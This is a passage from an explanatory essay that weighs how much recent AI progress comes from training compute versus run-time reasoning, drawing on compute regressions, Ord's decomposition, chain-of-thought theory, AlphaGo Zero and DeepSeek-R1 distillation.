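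Their headline finding is that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. This range comes from two models. Llama 2 70B, the best of the first period, scored 30.2 percent after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6 percent. Training compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models. At the estimated slope, that increase corresponds to a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the actual gain of 2.5. Across all 809 models, however, training compute explains only 32 percent of the variation, and the peculiarities of individual models explain 47 percent.

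The frontier result also depends on doubtful compute figures. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than four times the highest figure in Epoch AI's database, which is for GPT-6 Astra.

They repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best late model, with a score of 73.2 percent. They put its training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what 6ND gives if N is all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, so this figure is 18 times too high. With the correct figure, training compute rose about fourfold from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, instead of about 80-fold. At the same slope, training compute would account for roughly a quarter of the gain in log-odds rather than four fifths. This is a rough check, since correcting every mixture-of-experts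 model in the data would also change the slope.

Token use is a separate problem. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, because they had no data on how much compute those models used at run time. When they added them back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor. In a sample where token use does vary, leaving it out of the equation distorts the slope:

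estimated slope = β + γδ

Here γ is the effect of ten times as many tokens on the log-odds, and δ is the number of tenfold increases in token use that accompany a tenfold increase in training compute. If models with more training compute also write longer answers, the estimated effect of training compute includes some of the effect of the extra tokens. If all the models write answers of similar length, the slope is sound, but the regression can't show how longer answers would have changed the results.

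Excluding reasoning models doesn't fully separate training compute from inference compute either, because under the square-root rule, a 5,000-fold increase in training compute comes with about a 70-fold increase in compute per token. The regression is good evidence that scaling up models made them better at exams, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from a longer search for good weights and how much from more computation in each forward pass.

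### Facts that reasoning can't supply

The view is on firmer ground with factual knowledge. If a person's birthday is in neither the weights nor the prompt, a model can only guess it, however long it thinks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a version of this for what they call arbitrary facts, which don't follow from anything else. They let a procedure question a fixed model as often as it likes, without any outside source. For a question c with correct answer A, a trained model p̂ and a final response R̂, they showed that

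I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If the model has none and there are m equally likely answers, the probability of error is at least 1 − log 2 ÷ log m. For a birthday with 365 possibilities, that is 88 percent, and the true figure for a blind guess is 99.7 percent. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the bound.

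Their experiments with 14 reasoning models support the same conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy on factual questions. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Much of the increase in errors came from models answering questions they would have declined with less reasoning. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, such answers accounted for 95 percent of the new errors on SimpleQA. On a test of hard-to-find information, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent when it had a search tool. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many tokens made no difference to its accuracy.

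A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 percent, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts.

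Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those it hadn't stored. It helps mainly by retrieving facts the model stored during training. This fits the flat results that Zhao and colleagues found, because they compared shorter reasoning with longer, and they note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

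Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the additional forward passes contributed to the gain. The gains stopped at around 2,000 tokens, and real reasoning did better, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. Even recalling a fact from the weights can therefore take more computation than one token allows.

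Facts are a favourable case for the view, but they don't represent everything a model does. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues assumes that the answer can't be worked out. In multiplication or a mathematical proof, however, the question and the rules determine the answer, so a model that knows the rules has all the information it needs and can use more tokens to compute the result.

### From cost to location

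The argument from the ratio is an inference from where the compute was used to where an ability lies. Two ways of playing chess endgames can test it. An endgame tablebase lists the outcome with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Building it by working backwards from the final positions takes an enormous amount of computation, but looking up a position afterwards takes almost none. A brute-force solver has no table and no training. It uses only the rules to search through every line of play from the current position. Given enough time, both play the endgame perfectly. The ratio of compute used in preparation to compute used during play is huge for the tablebase and zero for the solver, so in both cases it correctly shows where the ability lies.

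A program that combines search with the table can play a position with nine pieces by searching forward until captures leave seven, then looking up the outcome. Each lookup still takes almost no compute compared with building the table, so the ratio per lookup is as high as before. But the program couldn't evaluate the nine-piece position at all without the search, and it would have to search much further without the table, so the ratio doesn't show how much either part contributes.

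A high ratio doesn't guarantee much stored ability. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same ratio, although the larger model is far more capable. Training on worthless text would raise the ratio as much as training on good text.

The per-token ratio limits how much search one token can contain, but not how much a long task can contain. If Llama 3.1 405B could work on a problem for 100 million tokens, it would use 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/470,000 of its training compute. But training covered every subject in the data. Suppose that a millionth of the training text, about 16 million tokens, dealt with the problem's branch of mathematics. Training on that text took 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of what the model would use on this one problem. This comparison understates what training contributes, because general skills learned from other text also help. Still, it shows why a small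 fraction of training compute can be a large amount of computation for one problem.

People who hold this view reasonably reply that a long chain of thought is only as good as its steps, and each step relies on judgement learned in training. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time solves it with probability 10⁻²⁰, and no practical number of attempts will help. At 95 percent per step, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time, and three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 74 percent. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise reports that larger models gain more from each inference token on harder and longer tasks.

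The strength of this reply depends on whether mistakes can be detected before the end of the problem. If each step is checked before the next begins, the weaker model needs 10 tries per step on average, or 200 for the whole problem, instead of 10²⁰ attempts. A model that does the checking itself still relies on judgement from training. A separate program, such as a proof checker, can check steps without relying on the model's weights, and many poor attempts can then make up for the lack of a few good ones. Training still determines how many tries the search takes. Even with a perfect checker, a model that found the right step only once in a million tries would need 20 million tries for the whole problem.

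## The view that recent gains come from computing more at run time

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best language models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through RL to write long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models have had more RL than their predecessors, and they also write many more tokens per question. Some researchers attribute the faster progress mainly to the extra tokens, and so to more computation at run time.

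### Why written steps add computing power

A forward pass goes through each layer only once, so the number of layers limits how many steps can each build on the one before. Generating tokens lifts that limit, because the token produced from the last layer's output enters the first layer on the next pass. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it can take 1.26 million sequential steps while generating 10,000 tokens.

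Suppose someone puts five cups in a row and rearranges them many times. A model can work out the final order by writing down the order after each rearrangement, which takes one small update per line. Without writing, it has to combine all the rearrangements within one pass. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds grows with the number of rearrangements, while the number of layers stays the same.

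Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number, they showed that:

- without a chain of thought, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve
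- with a chain of T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

Roughly, the model writes the value of one gate at a time and looks up earlier values when it needs them. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo a fixed number, which a model can do in parallel. A single layer was enough for the simplest form of this task. The other three, which included combining rearrangements and repeated squaring, are thought to require sequential steps. A few layers were enough for these tasks when the models used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed altogether.

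How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t tokens. They also proved that a transformer that writes t tokens can't do more than a Turing machine can do in roughly t² + n² steps. Their transformers use slightly more precise numbers as the text gets longer, so the starting point without a chain of thought is TC⁰, a somewhat larger class than AC⁰.

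| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, at most a slight extension |
| About n | Among others, everything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For example, about n² tokens are enough for a transformer to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Theorists believe that no transformer of fixed depth can do this for networks of every size without writing intermediate steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that this is unproven because it is still unknown whether TC⁰ and P differ.

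The theorems show that some setting of the weights makes good use of a long chain, but training still has to find that setting. Length alone isn't enough either. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, repeating the sentence "Let me think." added computation but no intermediate results, so it couldn't lengthen the sequence of dependent steps.

### OpenAI's o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose along a nearly straight line.

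The horizontal axes were logarithmic, however, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) adds that the line can be straight only in the middle, roughly between 20 and 80 percent, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Running a model thousands of times and keeping its best answer produces similar lines, so the shape alone doesn't show that o1 used its tokens better than brute force would.

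On a single attempt, o1 scored 74.4 percent on the AIME, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 9.3 percent. The charts showed that both training and inference compute helped, but not how much each contributed to this lead.

### Ord's decomposition

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two in October 2025, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. The analysis uses Epoch AI's test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic reasoning model from early 2025, and goes as follows:

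1. Choose a model to represent Sonnet 3.7 before its reasoning training. Ord used the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6.
2. Plot Sonnet 3.7's scores at several token budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and draw a line through them.
3. Read off the line what Sonnet 3.7 would score with as few tokens as Sonnet 3.6 used. The amount by which this exceeds Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL.
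4. Count the rest of the improvement, from that point up the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score, as the gain from inference.

If B is the score of the older model, R the score of the reasoning model, and "short" and "long" the two amounts of text, this is:

R(long) − B(short) = [R(short) − B(short)] + [R(long) − R(short)]

The first bracket is the gain from RL at equal tokens, and the second is the gain from using more tokens. Ord applied this to the hardest level of MATH (a set of high-school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), and a mock AIME.

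| Test | Gain from RL (points) | Gain from inference (points) | Total (points) | Inference's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers, so a user pays for about 30 times as many tokens on every question to get the extra 28 points.

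### Why Ho and Berg found an even split

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same pair of models and attributed about half of the gain to training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, they estimated how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. They fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for a family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute used for the older model. The ratio was about 10 for early reasoning models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

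One analysis split Sonnet 3.7's gain over Sonnet 3.6 into two parts by comparing Sonnet 3.7 with and without extended thinking, the mode in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. It attributed the gain with the mode off to training, and the further gain from switching the mode on to inference.

But even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so the half of the gain they credit to training includes some gain from inference. In Ord's figures for MATH, using 30 times as many tokens adds 28 points, or 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, two to three times as many tokens would be worth roughly 6 to 9 points. Moving those points from inference to training raises training's share from 18 percent to between 34 and 44 percent, which accounts for most of the disagreement.

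The rest of the difference may come from the units. Ho and Berg measured gains as multiples of compute, and the compute needed to gain a percentage point can vary greatly along the curve. Ord's split is better for comparing the two models at equal length, while Ho and Berg's describes what a user gains by switching on extended thinking.

### RL compared with inference

Sonnet 3.7 was an early reasoning model, and later ones have had far more RL. To estimate what that buys, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. Each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL. That is 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and about 16 per tenfold increase in RL. In the middle of the range, the score is therefore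 roughly

score ≈ constant + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(RL compute)

By this formula, 10 times as much RL has the same effect as about 3 times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much RL has the same effect as 100 times as much. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits the pattern. It shows accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew roughly 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about 10 times as much RL. On two other tests, o3 likewise needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but that comparison is weaker because the amount of RL in GPT-5 is a guess.

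Scaling RL was still worthwhile despite the shallow slope, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, ten times as much RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of 9 percent. Getting the same gain from inference would require three times as many tokens for every user question.

Each tenfold increase in RL adds proportionally more to total training compute as RL's share grows. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the July 2025 launch of its Grok 4 model suggested that RL had reached that level there. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL that would add relatively little to the total, and concluded that inference would then be the main form of compute left to scale. One reason may be that RL yields little information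 per FLOP.

The rule summarizes a few charts, mostly about one type of mathematics exam, and describes only the steep middle of each curve. More training could raise the score at which additional tokens stop helping, and comparing slopes would not show that. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* itself describes a higher plateau as one of the clearest signs of real progress.

### How firm the percentages are

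Ord's decomposition depends on Sonnet 3.6 being a fair stand-in for Sonnet 3.7 before RL. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, although it described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5. Ord notes that if the newer model also had better pretraining, some of the 6 points on MATH came from that, and the gain from RL was even smaller. But Sonnet 3.6 had already been through post-training. Any RL it had received raised the starting score, and the decomposition leaves that contribution out.

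The straight line is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. A realistic curve flattens near zero, so it lies above the straight line at the older model's token count, which raises the estimated gain from RL and lowers the estimated gain from inference. Percentage points also understate changes near either end of the scale. If the older model scored 5 percent on the mock AIME, RL raised this to 9 percent, and longer chains raised it to 54 percent, RL would account for 8 percent of the gain in points but 20 percent of the gain in log-odds. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from inference remained clearly larger than the gain from RL.

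All three tests are in mathematics and science, where long chains of thought help most. Ho and Berg found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and very little on writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. The decomposition also holds the test fixed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that in everyday use, longer runs may reflect larger tasks rather than more computation on the same tasks.

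Broader evidence partly supports Ord. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, found that much of the recent progress was possible only with more expensive models. It also found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. A new result may therefore need costly inference at first and become much cheaper within a year or two. Prices depend on hardware, model size, competition and the number of tokens, so these figures don't isolate the effect of longer chains of thought.

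### Reversing the order

A deeper problem would remain even with perfect data for many models. The decomposition changes the model first and the number of tokens second, and the shares depend on that order, because long chains of thought help only a model that has learned to use them. The following scores are invented:

| | Short answers | Long chains of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 20% | 25% |
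| After RL | 30% | 70% |

The total gain is 50 points, from 20 to 70 percent. If RL is counted first, as in Ord's method, it adds 10 points and longer chains add 40, so inference gets 80 percent of the credit. If longer chains are counted first, they add 5 points and RL adds 45, so training gets 90 percent. The split depends on the order because 35 of the 50 points appear only when RL and longer chains are combined. Averaging the two orders would give RL 27.5 points and inference 22.5, but that is just a convention for dividing the 35.

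Ord's data don't include the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens, but the appendix to OpenAI's o1 announcement has a rough substitute. Using GPT-4o's most common answer to each AIME question over 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. At the slope of the o1 inference chart, 64 times as much compute would add 54 points in the middle of the range. Voting is a weak way to use compute, and it added only 9 points for o1 too, but o1 still reached 83.3 percent. Repeated attempts couldn't make up for GPT-4o's lack of reasoning training.

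Ord accepts much of this, and writes that RL teaches the model to use longer chains productively. The 82 percent is therefore a good estimate of how much of the improvement would disappear if Sonnet 3.7 had to answer as briefly as Sonnet 3.6. It doesn't mean that 82 percent of the improvement could have happened without the training. But the interaction between training and chain length doesn't support the view that generation merely reads out stored ability either, because the trained model loses most of its gain when it can't write the longer chain.

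### Training compute after GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks like a good example of progress without more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably took less than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The article attributes the change to better post-training, which let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what would otherwise have taken $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

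OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, that would have required more experiments and training data than the company had time for, with competitors close behind. Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and serving users.

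GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the run-time view than it first appears. The tenfold saving in pretraining came from RL and longer chains of thought together, so, as with Sonnet 3.7, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 also probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

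Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute again, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimate in its database, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice the previous record, Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. The difference is within the margin of error, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* puts the 90 percent interval for even the most reliable estimates at a factor of three either way. The increase is also slower than the average since 2020, when training compute for frontier language models began growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have increased 6.5-fold in the 14 months between the two releases. Ord's claim that the growth of training runs had stalled is too strong, but the known records, which may miss larger runs, do suggest a slowdown.

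GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a newer model can score higher without writing more. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that it scored 2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of coding tasks while using a third as many tokens. On a broader index, the two models scored the same, and GPT-6 Astra again used fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar result for computer-use tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. OpenAI attributes the improvement to its work on pretraining, RL and alignment.

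If more tokens help GPT-6 Astra on the coding index, Ord's method would attribute a negative share of the 2-point gain there to inference and more than 100 percent to training. But using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean using less inference compute. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and at the highest setting the two cost about the same per coding task. If the higher price reflects a larger model with more active parameters, GPT-6 Astra may use nearly as much compute per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, with more compute used for each token.

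## The view that run-time search and training feed each other

GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor while writing far fewer tokens, possibly because OpenAI trained it on solutions that older models had found through long chains of thought, so it needs less search to reach them. That explanation is a guess, but the mechanism works well elsewhere. It leads to a third view, that there is no fixed answer to whether a capability comes from training or search. A developer can run a compute-intensive search once and train a model on the results. The model can then produce similar results with little computation, and its next search gets further because it starts from better guesses.

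In Millidge's terms, direct optimisation keeps producing better examples for amortised optimisation, so the limit that the examples set keeps moving.

### AlphaGo Zero

The cleanest case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher. It learned without any human games. Its neural network takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

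Here p is a probability for each possible move, and v is an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random weights and trained the network in repeated rounds:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a new position that the network then evaluates. The search favours moves with good evaluations so far, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
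2. The search turns its visit counts into new move probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p does.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π, and v closer to z, the actual result of the game.
4. If the new network wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best one, it guides the next round of search.

The quantity that training minimises is

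loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty for large weights

The second term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to predict, without searching, the move that the search would have chosen. The largest version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this amounts to about 1,160 rounds.

Silver and colleagues then measured its strength in Elo ratings, which convert into an expected score per game:

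expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

With search, at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. When it played the network's most likely move without search, it reached 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. (The paper prints the rating formula with e instead of 10, which would give one in 206, but its statement that a 200-point gap means a 75 percent chance of winning fits 10.) Nobody can check this figure by playing, because the ratings come from chains of games against players in between. Still, search clearly added a great deal, even after the network had trained for 40 days on the results of search.

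The network had also learned a great deal. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, used search on 176 graphics chips and was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's network, using one forward pass per move, would win about 37 percent of its games against it.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, which had learned to imitate a search. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

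### How much of a search fits into a network

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast "apprentice" network learns to imitate a slow "expert" search, then guides the search to make it stronger. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. After training on 400,000 moves from a search with 10,000 simulations per move, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search while using a single forward pass per move.

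They then let the network guide the search, and the guided version won 97 percent of its games against the original. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

Chess search is harder to train into a network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations directly. It solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain this result, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions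 were in the training data. In a tournament, however, the transformer finished 412 Elo points behind Stockfish.

The same tournament included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, each with and without search:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Expected score without search against with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
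| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 7% |
| Transformer against its teacher, Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 9% |

The Go and chess ratings use different scales, and the searches differ in length. AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations per move, while AlphaGo Zero had time for thousands, which may explain part of its larger gap. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger transformer would catch up with Stockfish. In small-scale tests, adding depth stopped helping at around 16 layers.

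A stored skill can still take a lot of compute to use, so the compute saved by training a network to replace a search depends on the network's size. The transformer has to evaluate each of roughly 30 legal moves separately, and Ruoss and colleagues say that it would do poorly in tournaments that limit compute. Stockfish, by contrast, searches with a small network built for speed.

### From board games to language models

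The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general form of the loop in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published the day after DeepMind's announcement. Calling a weak model many times can produce better judgements than calling it once. Training then teaches the model to give those better judgements in one call, and the cycle repeats. In Go the repeated calls form a tree search, but a model could also use them to break a question into parts or to think for longer.

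*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version called iterated amplification. A person divides a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. Unlike expert iteration, this needs no outside measure of success, such as winning a game. In the experiments, a fixed program replaced the person, and the model was trained on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The results don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way.

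Reinforcement learning on chains of thought does have an outside measure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program rewarded correct answers in the right format. Training then weighted each attempt by its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

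Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, A is +1.73 for those and −0.58 for the rest, so training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so some attempts have to succeed for training to have anything to reinforce. The attempts play the same role as the search in AlphaGo Zero.

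During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew steadily longer. Training of this kind teaches a model to search better and for longer at run time, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play Go without the search.

R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made a second model, R1, in four stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL, then had the resulting model write many answers and trained on the good ones, and finally applied RL again. The third stage resembles expert iteration, but it filters many attempts instead of using a tree search.

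DeepSeek also used R1's output to train six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek compared this kind of distillation with RL on a model of the same size. Distillation won easily, and other developers soon built on the distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of their work, includes one that nearly matched R1 itself:

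| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | RL | 77.9% |
| R1 | Four stages | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | RL | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32 billion parameters | Distillation from R1, then RL | 79.7% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | Distillation from R1, then RL | 43.1% |

DeepScaleR came within four points of a model about 20 times its size that had learned through RL alone. The smaller models could reuse reasoning that they had been unable to discover with the RL they received.

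But the smaller models distilled from R1 also learned to write long chains of thought, and they didn't always need much less arithmetic per token. The 32-billion-parameter model uses all its weights for every token, which takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 and uses only some of its weights for each token, which takes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the distilled model mainly saves memory.

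### Rollouts in the compute accounts

When a model writes an attempt during RL, it performs the same forward passes as when it answers a customer, so those FLOP are inference used for training.

AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. It played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations per move. If games lasted about 200 moves, this required about 9 trillion network evaluations. Updating the network used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. If each position took three times the compute of a forward pass, that equals about 19 billion evaluations, so self-play took more than 99 percent of the compute. Dividing the total by one forward pass gives a ratio of about 9 trillion, within about a factor of five of the 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who knew only this ratio might conclude that AlphaGo Zero's skill came almost entirely from training rather than search, although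 nearly all of the training compute was search.

Language models are different because they learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. R1-Zero's RL ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, generating them and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, not counting attention, which is 2 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Generation would have accounted for a quarter of that RL compute. Its share rises when a developer discards most attempts. If the developer keeps one in a hundred, generation takes 200N FLOP for each token kept and training takes 6N, so generation accounts for 97 percent of the total.

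How these FLOP are classified depends on why they are being counted. Ord counts inference during training as training compute, and notes that it would count towards the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their chips. It puts RL rollouts under internal inference, together with evaluations and the companies' own coding agents, and has a separate category for answers that a company generates for customers and later uses as training data.

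Training compute figures can also leave out search done elsewhere. The figure for a model distilled from R1 doesn't normally include the compute that went into R1. DeepSeek says it used no deliberately generated text in pretraining V3, but found many answers by OpenAI models on the web pages it had collected. So some of the inference that OpenAI ran for its users produced training data for a competitor.

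### Reasoning models as producers of training data

If developers can train models on search results, a reasoning model may be worth running even when it costs too much for most customers. Suppose a model with N parameters solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The search takes 20 million N FLOP. Training a successor of the same size on the one correct attempt takes 60,000 N FLOP, or 0.3 percent as much. If the successor then solves similar problems at the first attempt, each solution takes a thousandth of the compute used in the original search. A developer can also cut the dead ends out of the correct attempt before training, so that the successor learns a more direct solution.

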